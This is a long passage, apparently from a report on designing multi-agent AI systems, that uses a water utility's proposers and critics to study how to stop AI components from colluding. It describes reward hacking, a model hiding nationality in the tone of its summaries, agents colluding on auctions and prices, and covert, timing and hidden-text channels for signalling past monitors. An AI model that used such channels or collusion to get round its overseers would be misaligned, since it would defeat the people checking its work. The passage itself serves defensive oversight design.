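| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The incentives are nearly those of ordinary training |
| Waits for the real outcome | This is ordinary training |

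The researchers expect that predicting the action's usefulness will be the right choice in many cases, and they used this approach in their main experiments. At the utility, an engineer would score a proposed update by reading it, without waiting to see how the pumps perform. The engineer would therefore lack some of the best evidence about whether the update was any good.

### An inconclusive test of collusion

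Farquhar and colleagues also built an environment to test collusion directly. Two agents competed in a series of auctions, each with its own limit price, and the winner of each auction earned the difference between its limit and the price. Each agent had the higher limit in exactly half the auctions. The researchers expected agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to take turns winning for a penny. They expected MONA agents, which learned from one auction at a time, to bid up to their limits.

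The MONA agents bid up to their limits, as expected, but the ordinary agents ended up doing the same instead of taking turns. During training, some ordinary agents tried to collude by openly telling each other their limits. Others signalled with their opening bids, starting at 0.0001 when their limit was above average and at 0.01 when it was below. These attempts raised their rewards, but none led to stable collusion, and the researchers suspect a problem with the training set-up. Since ordinary training didn't produce lasting collusion, the experiment can't show whether MONA would have prevented it.

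### What MONA costs

A MONA agent will almost always earn less measured reward than an ordinary one, because it doesn't try to maximise the total. This is an advantage when the measured reward is misleading, as in the programming task, but a disadvantage when it is accurate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move in advance, so a MONA agent would have had difficulty learning it.

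The loss depends on the quality of the approval. In theory, if approval reflects the results an expert could expect after each action, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, and if approval is perfect, it finds the best possible strategy. Without approval, agents in Camera Dropbox learned the task only when the researchers let them look several steps ahead. A longer horizon improved their performance but also made them more likely to learn to block the camera.

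Heath tested approval from imperfect overseers. The original Camera Dropbox experiments calculated approval from a policy that already did the task correctly, which no real overseer could supply. Heath trained two small models to estimate the chances of intended behaviour and of hacking, and used the difference between the two estimates as approval. The best agent trained this way never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent.

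Short training may explain much of that gap. Heath's best agent had 1,536 training steps, while the original had about a million. An agent that seldom completes any task has few chances to show whether it would cheat, so the lack of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking, and recommended better monitoring first. That advice predates the message-board incident of July 2026. The case for accepting some loss of performance is stronger now, at least for components whose work people can't check afterwards.

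MONA also doesn't protect against a hack that fits in a single step. In the programming environment, some agents wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The designer therefore has to choose steps small enough to evaluate. A whole pump update is a step large enough to contain the access routine. MONA gives the proposer no credit for the routine's later benefits, but it penalises the routine only if someone notices it.

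### The training objective and the goal a model acquires

A myopic objective determines how developers score a component in training, but not which goals the trained component has. For example, one critic might aim only to find faults, while another aims to keep the control network open and reports faults only because it expects the utility to replace it otherwise. Both would write the same reviews during training and earn the same scores, so training would not favor the first.

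In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge this gap. During a task, an agent might reason about its own goals and choose a single action that commits its later selves to pursuing them. MONA gives it no incentive to do so, but the kind of agent that does well in training might also think this is a good idea. They don't think this will necessarily happen, but they consider it a reasonable concern.

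Reward can shape behaviour quite loosely. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model earned points for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out of its summaries and encoded it in the tone, as before. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, and that this tendency affected which strategies it tried.

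Some evidence points the other way. When the researchers used MONA to further train a Camera Dropbox agent that always blocked the camera, it stopped doing so and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a new agent needed. But training could correct the blocking because it happened in every game. If a critic behaved well throughout training and colluded only when the stakes were high, there would be no collusion for training to correct.

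A myopic objective therefore avoids teaching the utility's components to collude for later rewards, but it may not remove aims that a model already had when the utility bought it. Most buyers of AI models don't control the training done before purchase.

### Resetting memory and keeping the model fixed

Limiting a component's memory doesn't require knowing its goals. The utility could start every review from the same stored copy of the critic. The critic reviewing the 41st proposal would then have no memory of the 40th, so it couldn't return a favour or punish a betrayal. Drexler calls this a "checkpoint/restart" policy and adds that it makes a component easier to debug.

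The reset has to cover every place where a component can leave information. Notes in the shared workspace and comments in the pump software would survive a reset that cleared only the components' own memory. If the utility retrained its critics every few months on their own past reviews, that could restore some of the erased memory.

A commenter in the 2022 discussion saw another benefit. A component that sees only the question in front of it can't distinguish training from real use, so it can't safely restrict its deception to real use. The commenter expected training to remove any machinery for deciding when to deceive, because it would use capacity that could go towards correct answers. The argument is weaker if details in the question reveal that the use is real, as they may when a proposal given to the critic names real pumps and carries today's date.

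Memory resets also do nothing about copies that would all ignore the access routine whenever they saw it.

The main drawback is that components lose experience, so the utility's critics would forget that a certain pump gives false readings in cold weather. For engineering work, Drexler suggests a compromise: a separate component keeps a catalogue of successful designs in a standard form for the others to consult. The utility could keep a similar catalogue of confirmed faults, with fields for the pump, the cause and the repair. The critics would then benefit from past work without keeping notes, although a carelessly kept catalogue could become another way to pass messages.

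Resets are more useful when the model is fixed, meaning its weights don't change while it is in service. Auditors can rerun the same stored copy with small changes to the proposal and see whether its review changes for a suspicious reason. But a fixed critic that misses a problem will keep missing it until the utility replaces the critic.

### Separating the ability to learn from knowledge

Drexler's 2015 report contains a more ambitious proposal. It concerns a future in which AI systems can already build better AI systems but nobody understands how they work inside. He suggests using this ability to make a system smaller instead of more intelligent, in these steps:

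1. Instruct a capable AI system to build the most compact system that can still learn a wide range of subjects. The "MDL" in the title stands for *minimum description length*, a measure of how compactly someone can specify a system.
2. Teach copies of this nearly empty learner one speciality each, from material that people have selected and recorded. Drexler calls this control over inputs *knowledge metering*.
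3. Compress each specialist again, keeping only what its speciality needs. This can also remove its ability to go on learning.
4. Combine the specialists into a system that can do useful work.

The proposal relies on the difference between facts a system can work out and facts it has to be given. A powerful learner could derive much of mathematics by itself, but not the vocabulary of English, because logic doesn't determine which language people speak. Such facts take up space and are easy to teach later, so a compact learner would leave them out. Compression would also tend to remove specific plans for the outside world, because they depend on the same kind of facts.

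Drexler names several limits to this approach. People may find it extremely hard to judge what a system could infer from a sample of everyday knowledge. Specialists that are safe individually could combine into a dangerous whole. There is also no sharp line between the reasoning used to design a circuit and the reasoning used to plan a strategy, since both involve finding means to an end.

General language models have made the proposal harder to apply. Drexler observed in 2015 that machine learning already kept learning and knowledge apart, because researchers could specify a learner briefly and then train it on large amounts of data. This is still true of the training program, but a language model's ability to learn quickly comes from the same training as its broad knowledge. It can take on a new job from a page of instructions largely because it has already been trained on so much text.

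One commenter made this objection in 2022, arguing that the most powerful models learn from a large share of all text ever written and so share much of their knowledge. Drexler replied that, for some high-performance models, one of his six ways to impede collusion would then not contribute to safety. His reply is correct, but general models now do most of the work that his proposal would assign to specialists, so the problem affects most of the components a designer can buy.

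The utility can still withhold local facts by keeping them out of the critic's instructions and any files the critic can read. A critic can learn from public text that companies use several models to check one another, but not how many critics this utility has, which models they run on or whether the engineer inspects some proposals by hand.

### One narrow system or several that check one another

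Limits on knowledge are hardest to apply to critics. A critic needs to know how software opens a network connection to recognise the access routine, and needs to know something about deception to suspect that a comment in the code is misleading.

Yudkowsky drew a stronger conclusion in the 2022 discussion. Components that watch one another for deception have to think about AI systems, other minds and how an opponent would behave, and a system needs the same knowledge to deceive people. He would therefore build a single system that thinks only about one engineering subject (his example was designing microscopic machines) and not about AI design, its programmers or any other minds.

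His design includes an alarm that uses whatever imperfect tools exist for reading the system's reasoning, and goes off if the system begins to reason about minds. If that happens, the developers conclude that their basic assumptions about safety were wrong and end the whole line of research. He insisted that they should not just stop that train of thought and let the system continue.

A small calculation supports him on this point. Suppose the alarm has a 95% chance of catching each such train of thought, independently of the others. If the developers interrupt each one it catches and carry on, the chance that at least one of 20 escapes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If they stop for good at the first alarm, the system gets past them only if its first attempt escapes, which has a 5% chance of happening.

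Yudkowsky claimed only that this design had better odds than a group of systems that spy on one another, and he expected it to fail too. Another commenter doubted that anyone could know in advance whether engineers can design the necessary technology without thinking about minds. The same doubt arises on a smaller scale at the utility, where demand for water depends on when people get up and water their gardens. A program can learn these patterns without considering anyone's intentions, but an alarm would have to distinguish that program from one that does consider them.

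The alarm would also be useless on a general language model, which has learned about people and AI systems from the start. Yudkowsky wanted a system that begins without such knowledge, so his design requires the same separation of learning from knowledge that Drexler proposed in 2015.

The two are closer on engineering than their argument suggests. Drexler sketches a design system in which one specialist talks to the user and another turns the request into a physical specification. Other components, which don't interact with the user, do the design work, with some generating designs and others testing them in simulation. The testers find flaws by calculating stresses and temperatures, so they can check the designers' work without having to consider intentions or deception.

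Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree about tasks that involve opponents. Drexler wanted to use highly capable systems for strategic planning and mock attacks, but Yudkowsky considered these the subjects that make a system dangerous. Neither has evidence from systems as capable as the ones they were discussing.

The water utility can make a different choice for each task. A single optimisation program that models only hydraulics can write the pump schedules, and a simulator can test them. The program has no representation of a critic, so it can't collude with one. Changes to the control software require broader knowledge, and the engineer would have to catch a lone component's unintentional mistakes, so using several critics is worth the risk of collusion.

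The utility can still limit how much those critics need to reason about one another. It can ask them to list every network connection an update opens and compare the list with the permitted connections, instead of judging whether the proposer seems trustworthy. A critic can do this without considering the proposer's motives, and the engineer can verify the result. But this check won't reveal harms that nobody anticipated. To find those, some critic has to imagine what a hostile proposer might try.

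## Choosing how many components, which models and what voting rule

If the utility uses several critics to review changes to its control software, it has to decide how many to run, which models to use and how many objections should stop a change. These choices affect one another. An extra critic adds little if it overlooks the same faults as the rest, and a poor voting rule can let a faulty change through when only one critic notices the fault.

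### Five critics with a shared blind spot

The earlier estimate that all five critics overlook the same harmful change in only 0.032% of cases assumed that each misses 20% of them independently. Now suppose that half of each critic's misses come from one shared cause, such as a misleading page in the plant manual. This cause strikes all five at once, in 10% of cases. In the other 90%, each critic misses independently with probability *q*, where

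0.1 + 0.9q = 0.2, so q ≈ 0.111.

The chance that all five miss is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111⁵ ≈ 0.10002,

or about 10%. This is more than 300 times the figure for independent critics.

| Number of critics | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 10.0% |
| 20 | Practically 0 | 10.0% |

A second critic nearly halves the failure rate, but no number of critics can bring it below 10%. If the utility instead halves how often the shared cause occurs, to 5% of cases, only about 5% of harmful changes get past all five critics. Correcting the manual therefore reduces failures more than adding 15 critics would.

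If the critics agreed to ignore the access routine, the effect on the figures would be the same, because none of the five would object to it. Correcting the manual would not help in that case. The utility would need a critic with no reason to join the agreement.

### How many objections should stop a change

Suppose each critic also wrongly objects to 5% of sound changes, and that the critics make both kinds of mistake independently. The table compares three voting rules for the five critics.

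| Objections needed to block | Sound changes blocked | Harmful changes passed if all critics are honest | Harmful changes passed if two collude | Colluders needed to be certain of passing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.032% | 0.8% | 5 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.67% | 10.4% | 4 |
| 3 | 0.12% | 5.8% | 48.8% | 3 |

Under the majority rule in the last row, even two colluders succeed almost half the time, because all three honest critics must notice the fault to stop them.

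Letting any single critic block a change makes collusion much harder, but the utility loses more good work. With 200 sound proposals a year, five critics would block about 45. Twenty critics would block 64% of sound changes and, if they had the shared blind spot, would still miss 10% of harmful ones. Copies would block fewer sound changes because their false alarms tend to coincide. If all five always made the same mistakes, they would block only 5% of sound changes, but they would also miss 20% of harmful ones.

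The utility can reduce the harm from false alarms by inspecting a change after a single objection instead of rejecting it. If the critic has to name the lines it objects to and the engineer needs half an hour to check them, 45 false alarms a year take about 23 hours. The engineer may start to dismiss objections if most are wrong, so the utility could require two objections before an inspection, except for changes that affect network access or chlorine dosing, where one would be enough. A conventional program should sort the changes into these groups, because a colluding proposer would describe its update as routine.

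Inspection also lets an engineer use a critic that is right when the others are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. It is impossible to tell from the votes alone which lone dissenter is correct, but an engineer who can open the file can look for the network connection instead.

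### How alike current models are

Two accurate models agree often by chance, so a measure of similarity has to allow for this. If two models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, both are right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%. They therefore agree in 82% of cases about whether they get the question right. A simple measure of similarity is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

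If the models agree in 91% of cases and independent models would agree in 82%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Independent models score 0, and models that always succeed and fail together score 1. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure to distinguish between different wrong answers and to use the probability each model gives to each answer.

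They then had nine models judge other models' answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). A critic at the utility may likewise overrate the work of a proposer that resembles it, which is a reason to run the critics on a different model from the proposer.

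Different models can still make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. Their data came from multiple-choice tests and don't show why this happens. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend in over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did accurate models from unrelated developers.

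One pair in that study, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two. Idowu and colleagues point out that developers can copy and slightly modify an AI agent at almost no cost, so a buyer can't be sure that two products with different names use different models.

### How many independent votes a panel is worth

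Statisticians convert correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. For *n* critics whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

In the utility's example with a shared cause, ρ is about 0.44, so the five critics are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.44), or about 1.8 independent critics. The formula describes how much the average error rate varies, not the chance that all five miss a particular fault.

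Measured values for language models are similar. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their nine votes were worth 2.18 independent ones, and the first five would typically have been worth 1.96. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. The "correct" answer was whichever one most of 100 people chose, so some items are ambiguous, but Kohli also found about two effective votes in a comparison of AI answers.

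Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used a much larger panel of 32 models on three similar tasks and found that it did no better, with only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes on right-or-wrong errors.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two answers. The table shows the accuracy of a majority vote on a general set of questions and a safety set. The correlations and effective numbers come from the general set.

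| Panel | Models | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority correct, general | Majority correct, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% | 65.3% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| All frontier and small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

GPT, Claude and Grok, leading models from three different companies, were worth fewer independent votes than three models from Google. This estimate is uncertain because each of the three leading models made only about 30 mistakes on the 400 general questions. Their errors were much less correlated with those of the small models (0.07) than with each other's. Adding the small models to the panel made it more accurate on the safety questions but less accurate on the general ones.

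A weak critic can be more useful when any objection leads to an inspection. Suppose the utility already has one leading model that misses 20% of faults. If it adds a second leading model with the same miss rate and a correlation of 0.56, both miss a fault in

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.56 × 0.16 ≈ 13% of cases.

If it instead adds a small model that misses half of all faults but has a correlation of only 0.07, both miss in

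0.2 × 0.5 + 0.07 × 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 11.4% of cases.

Adding the poor critic is slightly better if these correlations hold for faults in pump software. It could still fail when the utility most needs it, because a capable proposer would choose a routine too subtle for a small model to recognise.

Choosing a panel on accuracy alone can fill it with models that make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them. This raised their own measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and made the majority vote slightly more accurate. The models they removed ranked in the top six for individual accuracy, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. The utility could similarly plant 100 known faults in old proposals, record which ones each model misses and choose models that share few misses.

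None of these studies measured willingness to collude. Two models could make different mistakes about pumps and still both gain from the access routine. Low error correlation better protects the utility against honest mistakes but is only indirect evidence that one of the critics would defect.

### Traits that pass between related models

Models can also become more alike when developers train one on another's output. Cloud and colleagues found a striking case in 2025, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

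1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of numbers.
2. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

A student model trained to imitate a teacher model's numbers sometimes answers that it loves cats, although none of its training data mentions them. Cloud and colleagues found that this mostly required the teacher and student to share a base model. Their mathematical explanation is that if two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's numbers also moves the rest of its behaviour closer to the other's.

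The utility would run this risk if it retrained its critics on proposals or reviews written by a copy of the proposer. The critics could pick up a tendency from that text even if an auditor found nothing wrong with it.

In most later experiments, using a different base model gave some protection. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a Qwen student got better at counting letters after training on general answers from a Qwen teacher with that skill. A Nemotron student did not measurably improve, scoring 9.5% compared with 9.3% for a control.

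Using models from different families doesn't fully prevent traits from passing between them. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student trained on a million number lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training. A Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The paper also cites work in which ordinary prose carried traits between model families more readily than numbers did, which matters here because the critics write their reviews in prose. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that transfer can occur between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures.

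Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in the open models they tested. It appeared when they used LoRA, a common method that saves computing power by training a small add-on to the model, and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also generally faded if the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. The simplest precaution is still to train critics on text that the proposer's model didn't write.

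### Using copies as critics

A designer should follow Drexler's advice and count copies as one source of information, because an engineer who treats them as independent will be far too confident that a proposal is safe. Suppose one proposal in ten is harmful. With the error rates used above, a review with no objections from one critic lowers the chance of harm to about 1 in 44, and five such reviews from independent critics lower it to about 1 in 22,000. If the five critics are copies that always respond alike, the chance is still about 1 in 44.

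Drexler also suggests that auditors probe copies by rerunning a stored critic on variations of the proposal, choosing each variation based on the last result. If each variation had an independent 10% chance of revealing that the critic was hiding a fault, 20 attempts would have a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of revealing it. Using copies helps here because what auditors learn about one applies to the others, at least when they have the same instructions.

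Copies of a model can catch some of one another's faults. One forum commenter reported that GPT-4 could recognise its own rule-breaking output if a separate session examined it without the prompt that had caused the violation. At the utility, a forged maintenance notice might trick the proposer into opening a network connection, but a copy that reviews the update without seeing the notice could still object. If the fault comes from the model's training or aims, a fresh session is much less likely to help.

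A commenter told Drexler that they knew of no way to stop copies from colluding. Drexler replied that many roles call for systems that aren't copies, such as proposers and critics, designers and testers, or actors and auditors, and that relying on a single copy, as many plans for safe AI do, is riskier than anything he proposes. These are reasons to use different models, but they only partly answer the commenter because neither shows how to make copies safe. A designer who can afford only one model therefore has to rely on people and on limits to the copies' authority for protection.

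### Numbers and diversity in a pricing experiment

Pricing experiments test more directly whether having more agents, or more varied ones, disrupts collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had AI agents sell the same product for up to 1,000 rounds. The agents couldn't exchange messages, but in most versions they could see one another's past prices. Each agent ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers ran every set-up ten times.

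Two agents told to value future profits settled on an average price of $1.80, which is 22% above the competitive price of $1.47. The researchers then varied the number of sellers and compared every result with that same $1.47. But the competitive price falls as sellers join the market. In their model, the price *p* satisfies

p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − s),

where *s* is each seller's share of potential demand. Solving this for each number of sellers gives the last two columns of the table.

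| Sellers | Average price | Increase over $1.47 | Competitive price for this number | Increase over that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Adding a third seller made the outcome worse for customers. Four sellers took 542 rounds to settle on similar prices, compared with 208 for three, and five sellers never did. Keppo and colleagues conclude that sustained collusion failed with five. But by the corrected comparison, even the lowest of the five final prices was on average 15% above the competitive level, so larger numbers of sellers weakened the effect but did not remove it.

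Differences between the agents had mixed effects:

| Pair of sellers | Increase over the competitive price |
|---|---|
| Two alike, both patient | 22% |
| One patient, one concerned only with the present round | 10% |
| One sees its rival's past prices, the other doesn't | 7% |
| One language model, one simple trial-and-error program | 2% to 8%, without settling |
| One model with 32 billion parameters, one with 14 billion | 21% |

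The trial-and-error program didn't respond when the language model tried to keep prices steady, but the smaller language model eventually followed the larger one's lead. Both language models are from the DeepSeek family, so this result shows that a difference in size isn't enough to prevent collusion, but it doesn't show what would happen between models from different developers.

Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with pairs of agents running on GPT-5-mini, five times each. Matching pairs raised prices by 57%. The increase fell to 36% when one agent was impatient and to 42% when one couldn't see its rival's prices. Differences between agents still reduced collusion with this more capable model, but much more of it remained than with the weaker one. Instructing the agents to avoid collusion worked better, bringing most pairs' prices down almost to cost. The utility can add such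 an instruction for free, but this offers little protection against a component that already has a reason to ignore instructions.

Critics may find it easier to collude than these sellers do, because critics only have to leave one item out of their reviews, while the sellers have to find a common price and resist undercutting one another.

### When a larger group is easier to corrupt

One argument against adding components comes from human politics. A commenter on Drexler's 2022 post cited *The Dictator's Handbook*, by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, to explain that new authoritarian rulers purge their inner circles because a rebel in a large circle has a better chance of gathering enough supporters for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people, and that designers can make AI systems far more diverse than a ruler's associates.

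Both can be right, depending on how many participants the plan needs. Suppose each critic would independently join a plan with probability 0.3.

| Rule for installing a change | Chance of enough colluders among 5 critics | Among 9 critics |
|---|---|---|
| Any three approvals are enough | 16% | 54% |
| Every critic must approve | 0.24% | 0.002% |

If a proposal needs only three approvals, adding four critics makes collusion easier because the proposer has four more potential accomplices, as in the ruler's circle. Adding them makes collusion harder if every critic must approve, since any one of them could refuse to collude and block the proposal. The utility should therefore never add critics without raising the number of approvals required.

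Idowu and colleagues describe a market in which one more competitor broke up coordination. Three French mobile operators had avoided selling low-cost plans, which would have taken customers from their more expensive ones. When a fourth operator, Free Mobile, entered the market, the other three launched cheap brands to protect their market share. A fourth operator with the same interests as the first three might have avoided low-cost plans too.

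### What the variety costs

Using several models means giving some roles to models that aren't the best available. This matters least for critics whose objections the engineer can check, because a weak critic can't cancel a strong one's objection. It matters more for the proposer and the installer, whose mistakes go directly into the work. The utility could keep its best model as the proposer and use other models for some of the critics.

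Each extra model also needs its own instructions, tests and contract. If a supplier updates its model, the utility has to measure again which faults the new version misses, since it may resemble the other models more closely. Suppliers can also withdraw a model at short notice, and a rule requiring every critic's approval would then stop all changes until the utility found a replacement.

Security is a harder trade-off, because adding suppliers makes it harder to keep the plant's details secret but easier to keep a bad change out. Proposals describe the control network, and any outside supplier that receives them could leak them. If each supplier had an independent 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, using five instead of one would raise the chance of at least one breach from 2% to 9.6%. But an attacker who took over one supplier would control all five critics if they shared that supplier,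 and only one if each critic had its own.

The utility can avoid part of this exposure by running a small open model on its own computers. This model is less accurate, but its mistakes are probably less like those of the leading models, and the proposals it reads never leave the building. The utility has to secure and maintain those computers itself.

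## Limiting communication between components

Critics that run on different models may start without a common plan, but they can make one if they can write to each other. Drexler therefore recommends a planned network with few links between components. Such a network is hard to design because components can pass information through anything they share. At the water utility, that includes the workspace, the queue for computing time and the pumps.

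Computer security researchers have worked on this problem since Lampson asked, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), how to run a program so that it can't pass information to any program except its caller. In the lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, Shmatikov distinguishes three kinds of channel. Legitimate channels are the outputs a program declares. Storage channels carry information openly through files and variables. Covert channels can be as indirect as the load on a machine. A covert channel that conveys information through the timing of events is called a *timing channel*.

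According to 2007 slides from Portland State University, covert channels arise from shared resources, and the risk grows as a system shares those resources more efficiently. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because sharing also makes a system cheaper to run.

### Finding the paths

The utility can map its paths in five steps:

1. List everything that one component can change and another can observe. Include people, because a component can influence what the engineer writes to another.
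2. Draw an arrow from each component that can change an item to each component that can observe it.
3. Remove every arrow that the task doesn't need.
4. Narrow the arrows that remain, so that each can carry less.
5. Record what passes along them.

Security engineers have long worked to find and limit covert channels. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) set out good practices for companies selling secure computers to the US government and for the people who evaluated those computers. A 2026 lecture at UC Davis teaches students to establish whether a covert channel exists and how fast it can carry information, then to remove it if possible and slow it down if not.

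Such a list can miss a path, but even the number of obvious paths grows quickly as components are added. A workspace that *n* components can all read and write creates *n*(*n* − 1) arrows. The utility's seven components have 7 × 6 = 42. With 20 critics instead of five, there would be 22 × 21 = 462.

Components can also influence each other indirectly, through a chain of messages. Suppose one critic can write only to the engineer, the engineer replies to the proposer, and the proposer sends a new version to every critic. The first critic can then influence what the other critics read, even though it has no direct channel to them.

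### The water utility's paths redrawn

The table covers the utility's main shared items, including the overseer and the catalogue of confirmed faults that it added to the starting design.

| Shared item | Who can change it | Who could observe it | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Every component | Every component | Remove it |
| Proposal | Proposer | Critics and engineer | Keep it, in a fixed format |
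| Reviews | Critics | Every component | Only the engineer and overseer read them |
| Reasons for a rejection | Engineer | Every component | Only the proposer receives them, chosen from a list |
| Queue for computing time | Any component that uses it | Any component that waits in it | Give each component a reserved period |
| Pump software and sensor readings | Installer, and the proposer through its code | Every component | The overseer reads them directly, and a program prepares a summary for the others |
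| Catalogue of confirmed faults | Engineer | Critics | The engineer writes every entry |

Until the engineer decides on a proposal, the only remaining communication between AI components is from the proposer to the five critics. The critics can no longer discuss the proposal or see whether another critic has objected.

Critics can still communicate indirectly through the engineer, because a critic's objection can affect the engineer's reply and then the next version of the proposal. But the engineer chooses the reply from a list, and the memory resets described earlier erase the critics' record of the intended signal.

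Portland State University's slides also describe a remedy Lampson gives for one of his examples, which is to give a confined program its own copy of what it reads. If each critic has a private copy of the proposal and the manual, no critic can tell when another opens a file.

The utility can't remove the channels from the proposer to the critics, because the critics have to read the proposal. These channels also carry the most information. A pump update may be hundreds of lines long, whereas a review can be a single line.

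### How much a narrow path can carry

If a sender can choose freely among *k* acceptable messages, its choice can carry up to log₂ *k* bits of hidden information. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. The table applies this limit to four things a component might control.

| What the component chooses | Possible choices | Hidden capacity | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line to report, or none, in a 500-line proposal | 501 | About 9 bits | The critic needs this choice |
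| The order of ten changed files | 3,628,800 | About 22 bits | Sort the files by name |
| The minute in an hour at which a review arrives | 60 | About 6 bits | Deliver all reviews together |
| Wording, with two natural options at each of 50 places | 2⁵⁰ | 50 bits | Replace free text with fixed fields |

A proposer would need only about 4.3 bits (log₂ 20) to tell the critics which one of 20 items to ignore. Narrow communication paths therefore don't prevent components that already have a plan from sending a short signal. They are more useful against components that still have to negotiate a plan, since that normally takes many messages.

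*AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for AI agents, accepts this limit. To leave only slow covert channels that people can model and monitor, it uses fixed templates and standard output sizes, batches requests into fixed time windows and limits how often an agent can send anything. The paper also notes that an agent can communicate by choosing whether to act, so the utility should require a review form from every critic for every proposal, even if the critic has nothing to report.

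Reid and colleagues warn that messages between agents can drift into forms that people can't follow. Fixed fields, such as a line number, a fault type and a measured value, also leave less room for this drift.

The proposal has to contain working code, so it needs different treatment. A conventional program can remove comments from the code, standardise its layout and sort anything that has no required order. Without the comments, the critics lose the proposer's explanation of unusual code, so the form could include one short field for it. That field would then be the obvious place to look for a hidden message.

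Another conventional program should carry the messages and record the sender, recipient, time and full text of each one. A language model in that position could alter what every component reads. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that a central planner creates a bottleneck and a single point of failure. A single program that carries all the messages has the same weaknesses. The components must not be able to read the record, or it becomes another shared workspace.

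### Clocks and shared services

Timing is the hardest channel to close completely. Slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 paper in which Steven Lipner considered giving each process a virtual time that depends only on its own activity, so that it couldn't detect how busy the others were. Lipner concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

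Hiding how long each critic takes slows down reviews. If one critic finishes in two minutes and another in 20, the system has to hold every review for 20 minutes. That delay hardly matters to the utility, whose updates already wait two weeks between stages, but it would be unworkable for a service that has to answer customers immediately.

Components also don't need a shared clock. Drexler argues that engineers must withhold one anyway to get exactly reproducible results. A language model normally learns the time only from its instructions, files or tools. The utility can therefore limit how much text a critic writes instead of how many minutes it runs, and leave the date off the proposal. But a pump schedule depends on the time of day, and sensor readings include timestamps, so some critics will still be able to work out the time.

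Shared computing services can also leak information through delays. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes how a cache, which stores recent results, responds faster when it already holds the requested result. The delay can therefore reveal what another agent has requested. Processing several agents' requests in one batch makes their response times depend on one another too. Separate caches and batches prevent these leaks but waste computing power.

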